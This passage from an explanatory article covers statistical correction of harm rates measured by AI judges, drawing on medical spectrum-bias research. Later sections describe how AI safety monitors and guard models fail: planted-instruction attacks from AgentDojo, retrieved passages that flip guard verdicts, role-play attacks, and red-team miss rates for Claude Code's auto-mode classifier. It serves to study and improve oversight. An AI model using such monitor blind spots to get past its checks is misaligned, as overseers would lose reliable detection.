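*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports counts that allow the same calculation on real labels. A model classified job postings as remote or not remote. In one group of 3,562 postings, it wrongly flagged 10 of 3,502 non-remote postings and missed 44 of 60 remote ones. In another group of the same size, it wrongly flagged 50 of 2,159 and missed 743 of 1,403. Correcting the first group's flag rate with the second group's error rates gives an estimate of −3.5%, when the true share of remote postings was 1.7%. Correcting the second group's flag rate with the first group's error rates gives 74%, when the true share was 39%. The difference in specificity between the groups causes most of the first error, and the difference in sensitivity causes most of the second, because remote postings were rare in the first group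 and common in the second.

### A weak judge magnifies the error

The bias formula divides by J, so the same shift biases the estimate more when the judge is weaker. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes this effect for a judge with a J of about 0.44, where small errors in the flag rate, sensitivity and specificity become large errors in the estimate. At that J, the specificity shift of 0.0049 in the second scenario would add 1.1 points instead of 0.54 points.

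The standard error also grows as 1/J, but the wider interval that comes with a weak judge gives little protection against the bias. The bias and the interval grow by about the same factor, so an interval that missed the truth by several standard errors with a strong judge misses it by about as many with a weak one.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checks transaction agents in production and found that it caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flagged 10% of turns, the corrected defect rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration because nobody had measured the judge's specificity, and because the correction needs the judge's sensitivity on single turns, while the paper had only its sensitivity to failure patterns.

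### More data narrows the interval around the wrong value

Neither the amount of traffic nor the number of human labels appears in the bias formula. Both appear in the variance, which Edwards and colleagues give as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{h}) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \hat{h}^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\hat{h})^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

for *n* judged conversations, *m₁* harmful validation cases and *m₀* harmless ones. Every term shrinks as the samples grow. In the second scenario, with a million conversations judged and a fifth of the validation cases harmful, the approximate results are:

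| Human labels | Corrected estimate | 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.69% | 0.55% to 0.83% | 0.20% |
| 30,000 | 0.69% | 0.64% to 0.74% | 0.20% |
| 300,000 | 0.69% | 0.67% to 0.71% | 0.20% |

The first interval misses the true value by about seven standard errors. Collecting ten times as many labels of the same kind increases the miss to about twenty standard errors.

Lee and colleagues point out that when the judged sample is very large, the interval's length depends only on the human labels, so an evaluator can calculate how many labels a given length requires. For a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% and a raw score of 30%, about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 percentage points. However, the interval measures only sampling error.

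The same condition applies to the intervals for corrected antibody rates in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021). In simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should in most practical settings, but the simulations assumed that the validation samples were random draws from the population's true positives and true negatives. The paper gives hospital patients as an example of a sample that would break this assumption, since on average they have more severe disease than other infected people. If the test also detects them more easily, the sensitivity measured in validation is too high and the corrected rate is too low, and testing more hospital patients would not fix the error.

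### Comparing two models with one validation set

Often the question is whether a new model, B, is more or less harmful than the old one, A. If one validation set supplies *s* and *c* for both, the specificity cancels when the developer subtracts one corrected estimate from the other, as Fiedler shows:

$$\hat{h}_B - \hat{h}_A = \frac{f_B - f_A}{J}$$

Suppose first that the judge has the same error rates on both models, though these may differ from its error rates in validation. The gap in flag rates is then J′ times the true difference, where J′ is the shared deployment value, and the estimated difference is J′/J times the true one. The estimate has the right sign, and the false alarms that distorted the worked estimates largely cancel out. Collot and colleagues rely on this case when they recommend choosing judges by J. In their simulation, each judge has the same pair of error rates for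 all five models it compares.

If the error rates differ between the models, the bias of the difference is the bias of B's estimate minus the bias of A's:

$$\frac{(s_B - s)h_B + (c - c_B)(1 - h_B) - (s_A - s)h_A - (c - c_A)(1 - h_A)}{J}$$

Rearranging the gap in flag rates shows when the sign goes wrong:

$$f_B - f_A = J_B(h_B - h_A) + (s_B - s_A)h_A + (c_A - c_B)(1 - h_A)$$

The first term has the same sign as the true difference. The other two would remain even if the models were equally harmful. If their sum has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude, the estimate makes the less harmful model look more harmful.

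When harm is rare, a small change in the mix of outputs can reverse a comparison between two models. Let A be the model from the first scenario, with a harm rate of 0.2% and 2% of its harmless outputs on sensitive topics. B halves the harm rate to 0.1%, but it refuses fewer legitimate questions, so 4% of its harmless outputs are on sensitive topics. The judge's error rates on each kind of output are unchanged. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.198% on A and 0.296% on B, and the flag rates are 0.336% and 0.365%. Dividing the difference in flag rates by a J of 0.8835 makes B appear more harmful by 0.03 percentage points, when it is really less harmful by 0.1. With a million conversations from each model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.05 points, so the developer would confidently conclude that B is more harmful. An increase in sensitive topics from 2% to 3.4%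 of harmless outputs would be enough to hide the improvement completely.

The correction cannot prevent this reversal, because dividing the difference in raw flag rates by a positive J makes it larger without changing its sign. Fiedler measured such a reversal on biology questions.

The standard remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each group, which takes more labels. Edwards and colleagues accept a single pair of rates only where the errors are the same in every group being compared. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* compares prompts instead of models, but the same algebra applies. An automatic scorer judged whether six models had made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists, and a second language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels. The two agreed on 92% of 288 audited responses. The scorer's false-positive rate was 1 in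 38 under one prompt and 7 in 21 under another, although these counts are too small to rule out equal rates. On 300 matched cases, the scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up prompt that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. By the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For another pair of prompts, the difference was 11.3 points by the scorer and 7.0 by the reference labels. Correcting each prompt with its own error rates, estimated from 48 labelled responses per prompt, gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Because there were no human labels, these figures show that the two automatic labellers disagreed but not which was right.

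### When the uncorrected flag rate is nearer the truth

The raw flag rate has an error of its own:

$$f - h = (1 - c')(1 - h) - (1 - s')h$$

The flag rate differs from the true harm rate by the false alarms minus the missed harm, and these cancel at one harm rate. Lee and colleagues show that the flag rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For the deployment error rates in the two scenarios, the crossing points are 0.64% and 1.9%. *Catching One in Five* concludes that any rate above zero from a low-sensitivity judge is an undercount, but this holds only when the harm rate is above the crossing point. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 2.2% of turns if 1% were defective.

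Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, calculate when the raw rate in an antibody survey, the share of people who test positive, is close to the true prevalence. For a test with 94% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, the raw rate stays within one percentage point of the truth up to a prevalence of 26.5%. They reviewed 314 surveys, and about three quarters did not correct the raw rate for test error. Among the 122 uncorrected surveys that reported both error rates, 60% should have been within a point of the truth. That calculation assumes that the reported error rates hold for the people surveyed. A tolerance of one point makes sense for infections that affect several people in a hundred, but at a harm rate of 0.2%, an error of one point is five times the rate itself.

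Whether to correct then depends on how far the validation false-positive rate is from the true one. Call the validation rate *a* and the deployment rate *a′*. In traffic with almost no harm, the raw flag rate is too high by about *a′*, and the corrected estimate is off by about (*a′* − *a*)/J. The correction does better when

$$(1 - J)\,a' < a < (1 + J)\,a'$$

For a J of 0.9, the correction improves on the raw flag rate only if the validation false positive rate, *a*, is between a tenth of the deployment rate, *a′*, and 1.9 times it. Missed harm changes these limits somewhat. In the first scenario, where *a′* is 0.198% and the harm rate is 0.2%, *a* would have to be between about 0.03% and 0.28%, but it was 2.55%. The raw flag rate of 0.34% is therefore much closer to the true harm rate than the corrected estimate of −2.5%, and also closer than the zero that the developer would report. In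 the second scenario, *a* is about a sixth of *a′*, just inside the range, and the corrected estimate of 0.69% is only slightly closer to the true rate than the raw 0.73%.

The raw difference between two models is more accurate than the corrected one whenever it has the wrong sign or is too large, because dividing by J moves it further from the truth. Fiedler simulated a true accuracy gap of 5 points, with a judge whose J was 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on the other. At the largest mismatch, correcting both models with the same J gave a more biased estimate than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

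## How much accuracy varies between settings in medical testing

The bias formula converts a change in sensitivity or specificity into an error in the harm estimate, but a developer still needs to know how large a change to expect. Medical researchers have measured such changes for almost fifty years. Ransohoff and Feinstein began this work in 1978, after several promising diagnostic tests had failed in ordinary practice. They observed that studies of a test could include too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. Their discussion of the patient spectrum gave spectrum bias its name, although Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the phrase.

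### One test, different patients

A urine dipstick is a strip that reacts to signs of infection, such as an enzyme from white blood cells. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) studied the strip in 366 consecutive adults whose doctors were checking them for a urinary infection at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. The strip's accuracy differed between patients whom doctors had thought likely to be infected and the others. Since the patients were consecutive, nobody had picked out the obvious cases.

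*The urine dipstick test useful to rule out infections*, a meta-analysis, reports that the enzyme strip had a sensitivity of 62% (95% interval 54% to 71%) and a specificity of 70% (60% to 81%) in 33 studies of patients outside urology. In urology patients, sensitivity was 86% (68% to 100%) and specificity was 93% (81% to 100%), but these figures come from only two studies, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

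*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared two populations using nearly the same method. Two experienced pathologists used microscopy to look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach biopsies from 106 shipyard workers in Portugal and 102 hospital outpatients in Mozambique, all with indigestion. The reference test was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA. Microscopy found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal, a sensitivity of 96.2% (90.4% to 98.9%), and 63 of 95 in Mozambique, a sensitivity of 66.3% (55.9% to 75.7%).

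By PCR, 98.1% of the Portuguese group and 93.1% of the Mozambican group were infected, so the infection rates alone gave no reason to expect a 30-point fall in sensitivity. Microscopy was positive in 63.7% of the Mozambican group. Dividing that figure by the Portuguese sensitivity, and assuming no false positives, would have given an estimated infection rate of 66% rather than 93.1%.

Lunet and colleagues think the Mozambican patients carried fewer bacteria. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% in Mozambique were of mild density, against 5.0% in Portugal. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because nobody could grade the density of the infections that the microscope missed. The laboratories also prepared the DNA from frozen tissue in Portugal but from preserved tissue in Mozambique. But if PCR missed infections in Mozambique that microscopy also missed, the microscope's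 true sensitivity there was even lower. Only two Mozambican patients were positive by microscope and negative by PCR, and counting both as infected would raise the sensitivity to just 67%.

The same thing happens when the test is a person's judgement. Some American police officers are trained to examine drivers and identify the type of drug that has impaired them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that US prosecutors usually cite for these officers' accuracy. In a 1985 laboratory study it covers, the officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug that volunteers took at more than one dose. The accuracy that the study highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

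One of the field studies included only drivers who had already been arrested and were obviously impaired on a quick examination. The specially trained officers decided that all of them had taken drugs, and were right 94% of the time. Kane notes that picking drivers by coin toss would have been right just as often, because 94% of them had drugs in their blood. The officers' sensitivity also depended on the drug. In the same study it was 91% for PCP and 19% for cocaine, and Kane considers such figures upper bounds because drivers whom officers cleared got no laboratory test (verification bias). A single sensitivity for "drugs" would therefore depend on which drugs were popular locally, just as a judge's sensitivity for "harm" depends on the kinds of harm in the traffic.

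Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for ruptured silicone breast implants. MRI was 14 times as accurate in studies of women with symptoms of rupture as in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as accurate as in studies that included both. These ratios presumably refer to the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. A test with one-fourteenth of that ratio, about 5.8, could have 71% sensitivity and 71% specificity. Pavlou and colleagues give no interval for either ratio.

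### Removing the borderline cases

The groups in all of these comparisons could differ in several ways at once. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, isolated the effect of borderline cases by removing them from a single dataset. They selected 856 of the 4,185 participants in a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county with many early COVID-19 cases, and weighted them to represent all the participants. For each person they compared several antibody tests with a reference test that measured how well the blood neutralised a stand-in for the virus. A reading of 20 or more on the reference test counted as positive.

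Einhauser and colleagues then removed all 241 people with readings between 1 and 100 and recomputed accuracy for the 615 clear-cut cases. They fixed the cut-offs in advance and ran the analysis once to avoid searching for a dramatic example. Early test developers used similarly clear-cut samples, because they took positive samples from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and negative samples from before the pandemic.

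| Antibody test | Sensitivity stated by the maker | Sensitivity, all 856 people (95% interval) | Sensitivity, 615 clear-cut cases (95% interval) | Specificity, all, then clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 99.5% | 97.2% (95–98%) | 99.5% (97–100%) | 99.7%, 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 98.8% | 93.9% (91–96%) | 100% (98–100%) | 99.7%, 99.9% |
| The researchers' own test | 96% | 89.2% (86–92%) | 98.2% (95–99%) | 98.9%, 99.1% |
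| YHLO | 97.3% | 85.3% (81–89%) | 95.9% (92–98%) | 99.4%, 99.5% |

The manufacturers' sensitivity figures are close to those in the clear-cut group. When the borderline cases were added back, the weakest test lost the most, about 10 points, while the best lost about 2. So the tests' ranking on clear-cut cases gave little indication of how far apart they would be on the whole population. The two Roche tests were half a point apart in the clear-cut group and more than 3 points apart among all 856 people.

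Specificity hardly changed, and its intervals overlap for every test, which limited the error in a prevalence estimate. About 8.6% of residents were truly positive. At the error rates measured on everyone, the YHLO test would flag 7.8% of residents. A researcher who corrected that figure with the error rates from clear-cut cases would get 7.7%, about a tenth below the true figure.

Researchers can also lose the hard cases by excluding results they can't read. Schuetz and colleagues, whose work Pavlou and colleagues describe, pooled studies of a CT scan for diseased heart arteries, in which calcium deposits can make parts of a vessel unreadable. They calculated the area under the curve, the chance that a test ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one. It was 0.93 when they counted each unreadable result as an error, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled unreadable results in other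 ways, including leaving them out.

### Severe cases against healthy controls

A case-control study recruits sick people and healthy people separately. The sick often come from hospitals and tend to have advanced disease, while the healthy often have no complaint that could be confused with it. Pavlou and colleagues report that a 1999 review of 184 accuracy studies by Lijmer and colleagues found that this design overstated a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited one group and then determined who was sick. If "performance" again means the diagnostic odds ratio, this would make a test with 84% sensitivity and specificity look like one with 90% for both.

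Even when a study recruits everyone from the same place, it can overstate accuracy if staff choose whom to include. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that did not enrol consecutive patients overestimated accuracy by 50%. They illustrate this with ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. Kline and colleagues enrolled consecutive patients, had emergency clinicians do the scans, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Other studies on the topic, with non-consecutive patients, reported 100% sensitivity and 92% to 100% specificity. They may have left out complex cases, people who were hard to scan and ambiguous results.

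However, a case-control design doesn't always inflate the result. *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests* reviews studies of a rapid test for current infection. Excluding the case-control studies gave a pooled sensitivity of 76.6% (72.4% to 80.3%) and a specificity of 98.5% (98.0% to 98.9%), about the same as for all the studies. The threefold figure is an average over many tests, so researchers can't correct a case-control result just by dividing it by three.

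Pavlou and colleagues add that case-control studies are still the typical first validation for deep-learning algorithms that read medical images, because such studies are more convenient. In clinics, these algorithms will also have to read images from patients with several illnesses and patients whose condition only resembles the disease.

### Accuracy and prevalence across thousands of studies

Other researchers have examined whether accuracy changes with prevalence across many studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. The review excluded case-control studies, because investigators set the prevalence in those. Prevalence had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity in about a third of the meta-analyses. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence, and sensitivity showed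 no overall trend.

Individual tests vary widely around these averages. Within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points from the lowest to the highest prevalence. In studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, prevalence ranged from 25% to 82%. Over that range, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

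A much larger comparison, published in 2023, covers 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and again leaves out case-control designs. It divides the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest (1.37 to 1.58), and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). Both trends were steady across the quarters. At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% and 90% in the highest. An odds ratio of 0.47 roughly doubles the false-positive rate of any fairly specific test.

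The smaller comparison may have included too few studies to detect the trend in sensitivity. Reviewers have rarely looked for such trends. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the 6,909 studies discussed spectrum effects as a possible influence on accuracy.

*Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, a letter in reply to the larger comparison, argues that the association was to be expected and does not contradict the usual teaching. The 6,909 studies concern different tests for different conditions, and a study of lung clots has no logical link to one of *H. pylori*. The letter adds that a low-prevalence setting requires very high specificity. If doctors use only very specific tests where a disease is rare, specificity will be higher there, even if no test changes its accuracy between settings.

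This could explain a pattern across different tests, but much less of a pattern within a meta-analysis, which usually pools studies of one test for one condition. The statisticians had defined low and high prevalence separately for each meta-analysis, and they found trends in the same directions when they fitted a model within each one and pooled the results. The data do not rule out that doctors set one test's threshold differently in different places. According to the letter, a test's sensitivity can depend on the spectrum, since a home pregnancy test works better as more days pass after conception, but its specificity should stay the same everywhere. The smear-test figures below are hard to reconcile with constant specificity.

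### Why accuracy follows prevalence

A change in prevalence alone cannot alter sensitivity or specificity, so anything that changes accuracy must also change prevalence or be an artefact of the study's measurements. Severity can change both accuracy and prevalence, as the threshold model showed.

Referral also helps explain why the smear test that Elie and Coste analysed had a much lower specificity in referral clinics than in routine screening. Of their 1,781 women, 461 had been referred to a clinic because an earlier smear looked abnormal, and 62% of them had the disease, compared with 5% of women attending for screening. If whatever caused a healthy woman's first abnormal result was still present, it would probably cause another.

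Some of that difference came from the people reading the smears. The routine readers knew the clinical context. When two pathologists read the same slides without knowing it and settled their disagreements, if necessary with an independent expert, the difference in specificity between the two settings shrank from 34 points to 15, and the difference in sensitivity from 23 to 14. A reader who expects disease may call a doubtful slide positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, the pattern that the large comparisons found. The second reading was also more careful, so expectation may not explain the whole change.

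An imperfect reference test can produce the same pattern even if the accuracy of the test under study never changes. Suppose for a moment that the reference is sometimes wrong. It has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while the new test has 90% and 98%, and the two make their mistakes independently. The measured sensitivity is the share of reference-positive people whom the new test also calls positive. If *p* is the true prevalence, this is

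$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.95\,p + 0.02 \times 0.05\,(1-p)}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

At a prevalence of 50%, the measured sensitivity is 86%. At 5% it is 46%, because half of the people the reference labels as sick are healthy, and the new test correctly clears nearly all of them. The measured specificity rises from 94% to 98% as prevalence falls. A researcher comparing the two settings would wrongly infer a large spectrum effect. Errors in human labels of AI outputs could create the same false appearance, so an apparent drop in a judge's sensitivity on low-harm traffic calls for a check of the labels before anyone attributes it to the case mix.

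Kohn, Carpenter and Newman describe five kinds of bias in accuracy studies, including spectrum bias and bias from an imperfect reference standard, and work out whether each raises or lowers sensitivity and specificity.

### A rule for the direction, and where it fails

According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed in a high-prevalence population will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a population with lower prevalence. The results of the large comparisons fit this pattern on average.

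If an AI judge followed this rule, a developer whose validation set contained more harm than the traffic would get a corrected harm rate that was too low, because the developer would subtract too many false alarms and overestimate the share of harm the judge catches. For example, if the accuracy of the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate changed by the average ratios from the 6,909 studies, its sensitivity in the traffic would be about 86% and its false-positive rate 0.95%. At a true harm rate of 1%, it would flag 1.8% of conversations, and the corrected harm rate would be −0.2%. Nobody has shown that AI judges follow the medical averages, and there would be no reason to expect it if the validation set contained more harm only because staff had added randomly chosen harmful conversations from the same traffic.

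Medical studies that recruit severe cases and healthy controls separately report higher sensitivity and specificity than the test has in ordinary use. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compared hospital ear, nose and throat patients with orthopaedic patients, the test had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In the second, on the general population, it had 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of the doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report and 50% according to the second.

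In their two-humped simulation, sensitivity did rise with prevalence, but they attribute this to the distribution they chose. If the additional sick people had mostly been mild cases, sensitivity could have fallen instead.

A change in the definition of disease can reverse the relation between sensitivity and prevalence. Doctors confirm a urinary infection by growing bacteria from the urine and counting them, but studies use different minimum counts. In *The urine dipstick test useful to rule out infections*, the combined dipstick had a sensitivity of 67% (53% to 87%) across 11 studies that required at least 10,000 bacteria per millilitre, and 80% (76% to 86%) across 27 that required at least 100,000. A stricter definition lowers prevalence because fewer people count as infected, but those who do have heavier infections, which the strip may detect more easily. The intervals overlap and the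 two sets of studies had different patients, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

*H. pylori* is a different kind of exception, since sensitivity differed by 30 points while prevalence hardly differed. An AI judge's error rates may likewise differ between the validation set and new traffic even when the harm rate is the same in both.

### "Bias" or "effect"

Researchers disagree about what to call this variation. Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 for "spectrum effect", and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer it, because accuracy varies between groups of patients. On this view, a sensitivity measured on severe cases is correct for those cases, and a doctor errs only by applying it to other patients. Willis in 2008 accepted "spectrum bias" where a test's true performance differs from what its user expects.

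Even if the Portuguese study of *H. pylori* had been flawless, its sensitivity would still have been wrong for Mozambique, so doctors there needed a measurement from their own patients. Calling this "bias" can lead people to try to improve the study's design instead, because the word suggests that the design was bad.

Goehring and colleagues proposed in 2004 to distinguish a "spectrum effect" from a "spectrum bias". Elie and Coste adopted the distinction, although they concede that "bias" may mislead readers. Under these definitions, a spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients. It is a spectrum bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios. A doctor multiplies the odds of disease before a test by the likelihood ratio for the result to get the odds after it. The positive ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and the negative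 ratio is the share of sick people whom the test misses divided by specificity. For an exercise test for heart disease, Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a positive ratio of 17.0 in patients with normal or low blood pressure and 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure.

Elie and Coste found that age affected the smear test's sensitivity or specificity in routine readings but did not affect its likelihood ratios once they had allowed for other factors. They therefore counted age as a source of spectrum effect and not of spectrum bias. For a test with only two possible results, though, this distinction cannot be exact. Writing LR⁺ and LR⁻ for the two ratios,

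$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{LR}^+ - 1}{\text{LR}^+ - \text{LR}^-}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \text{LR}^+ \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Unless a test is useless, if its sensitivity or specificity differs between two groups, at least one of its likelihood ratios must differ too. Before adjustment, the positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women. The difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, but that may only be because the study was too small to detect it.

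One likelihood ratio can stay the same while the other changes, and only the positive ratio matters to a doctor interpreting a positive result. A developer estimating a harm rate needs to know the sensitivity and false-positive rate themselves. Suppose that in new traffic the judge's sensitivity halves from 90% to 45% and its false-positive rate halves from 2% to 1%. The positive likelihood ratio is still 45, so at a harm rate of 1%, 31% of flagged conversations are still harmful, and a reviewer who reads only flagged conversations would not notice the change. But the flag rate is now 1.44%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives an impossible harm rate of −0.6%.

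## How validation sets for AI judges are assembled and what each choice hides

Medical studies overstate a test's accuracy when they compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, and developers of AI judges can make the same mistake. Because a random sample of traffic contains few harmful outputs, developers collect or write extra ones, and most ways of doing so overrepresent some kinds of cases relative to the traffic.

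The table lists six common choices and the error each usually causes in the accuracy figure. "Too high" means higher than the judge's true accuracy on deployment traffic.

| How staff build the set | Over-represented | Under-represented | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picking clear examples | Overt harm, plainly harmless text | Borderline cases | Too high | Too high |
| Dropping items on which labellers disagree | Undisputed cases | Borderline cases | Too high | Too high |
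| Reusing red-team transcripts | Deliberate attacks and harmless text that resembles them | Harm that nobody was trying to cause, ordinary chat | Either | Usually too low |
| Generating synthetic cases | Whatever the generating model writes easily | Harm it refuses to write, ambiguous situations | Usually too high | Either |
| Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless items | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Correct if staff sample each class at random from the traffic | Same condition |
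| Labelling mainly what the judge flagged | Flagged outputs | Harm that the judge missed, harmless text that it passed | Too high | Too low |

### Clear examples

Staff who pick examples of what a policy forbids tend to choose obvious violations, and the harmless examples beside them tend to be obviously harmless. By the bias formula, the obvious violations lower the harm estimate by inflating the judge's measured sensitivity, and the obviously harmless examples raise it by inflating the measured specificity.

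Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested judges that screen the actions of AI agents, which send email, move money and operate other software for a user. One test set was 60 curated tool calls. Another had 35 planted instructions and 97 legitimate requests from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 85% of the curated violations and 54% of the planted instructions. Its false-positive rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

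Suppose a developer validated Llama Guard 3 on the curated set and then used it on traffic like AgentDojo's, with a true harm rate of 1%. If only the sensitivity differed, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate the harm rate at 0.6%. With the extra point of false positives also included, the estimate would be 1.9%. These samples are too small to detect a one-point difference, since the 10% figure alone has a standard error of about 3 points.

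The definition of harm also changed between the two sets. Ray attributes the low score on AgentDojo to Llama Guard's training, which covered harmful content but not violations of an agent's instructions. A request to send a payment contains nothing offensive, and whether it is harmful depends on who made it.

General-purpose models also did worse on AgentDojo. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had areas under the curve, the ranking measure used for the heart scans, of 0.98 and 0.998 on the curated set and about 0.81 on AgentDojo. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this drop because the measure does not depend on one. But AgentDojo's labels depend on where an instruction came from, and some planted instructions look harmless as text. Models from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with those labels. The drop therefore combines harder cases with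 a different labeling definition, and Ray says that establishing the cause would take a study with several human annotators.

### Disputed items and missing context

Developers often ask several people to label each item, then drop the items on which the labelers disagree. This removes the same borderline cases that hand-picking leaves out. Without its borderline transcripts, for example, OpenAI's coding monitor would have had a sensitivity of 98% instead of about 76%.

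Suppose labellers disagree about 20% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and a panel settles those cases. The judge flags 95% of undisputed harmful outputs and 55% of disputed ones. It also flags 0.5% of undisputed harmless outputs and 15% of disputed ones. Over all cases, its sensitivity is 87% and its false-positive rate is 1.2%, but a developer who drops the disputed cases measures 95% and 0.5%. If deployment traffic has the same shares of disputed cases and a true harm rate of 1%, using the developer's measurements to correct the judge's flag rate would give an estimated harm rate of 1.7%.

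A judge can also fail on cases that no labeller would dispute. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks, showing them each query once alone and once with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Many products add retrieved documents to a user's question in this way. The passages were harmless, so the correct label stayed the same and any change in accuracy came from the added context. The guards changed their verdict on 3% to 24% of queries, or 10.9% on average, and on average 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, and about 90% of its changes were from right to wrong, so its sensitivity fell by about 19 points.

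In a test on 54,179 responses from eight models, adding passages to the judge's context changed the verdict in 8.4% of cases on average. In a sample of 150 changes labelled by hand, 64% were from right to wrong. A single passage caused almost as many changes as ten. Asking the judges to reason for longer and telling them about the added context helped only slightly. A developer who validates a judge on bare queries, but whose product retrieves documents, is therefore likely to overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

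Leaving out context can also make a judge look worse than it is. Ray took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, one in which the user had requested the action and one in which the request came from an untrusted document. The action was identical in both, so a judge that saw only the action would do no better than chance. When shown the source of the request, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the unauthorised version as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting a tie as half. A 3-billion-parameter model did so 56.1% of the time.

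### Red-team transcripts

A red team is a group of people or models that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Its transcripts are a ready source of harmful cases, but they can make the judge's sensitivity look too low or too high. If the red team was trying to get past the judge, its attacks are harder to catch than ordinary harm. If it was trying to make the underlying model misbehave, it may have kept the most blatant successes, which are easy to catch.

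Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on those attacks and on others Anthropic had never seen. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

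Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures, which would make the miss rate higher than in ordinary use. The attacks were also more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and open malice may be easier to recognise than a careless mistake. We can't tell from these figures which effect is larger. The 7% also includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so it may be too low even for attacks of this kind.

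A set that contains only attacks also cannot measure specificity. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the guard model that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, runs in front of its customers' AI systems. The paper's test sets came mostly from real traffic and covered kinds of threat that had been getting past the guard.

| Kind of threat | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
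|---|---|---|
| Gambling requests | 43% | 18% |
| Attacks framed as role-play | 97% | 67% |

A developer who tested this guard only on role-play attacks would report a sensitivity of 97% without learning that it blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play. Harmless text from red-team work, such as a failed attack or a legitimate request in the same style, tends to resemble an attack, so the false-positive rate on it will usually be higher than on ordinary chat.

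Role-play attacks put familiar kinds of harm into an unfamiliar form, so the definition of harm stayed roughly the same. The guard's training had not covered gambling, so its low sensitivity there reflects a wider definition of harm as well as a different mix of cases.

Ming and colleagues chose threats that were already getting through, so the guard's results on them are weak evidence of its accuracy on traffic as a whole. Part of Sangfor's method of finding new threats picks out conversations unlike the guard's training data, groups similar ones, and sends a group to reviewers only if it has at least 30 members. Harmful conversations that resemble few others would never reach reviewers this way.

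### Synthetic cases

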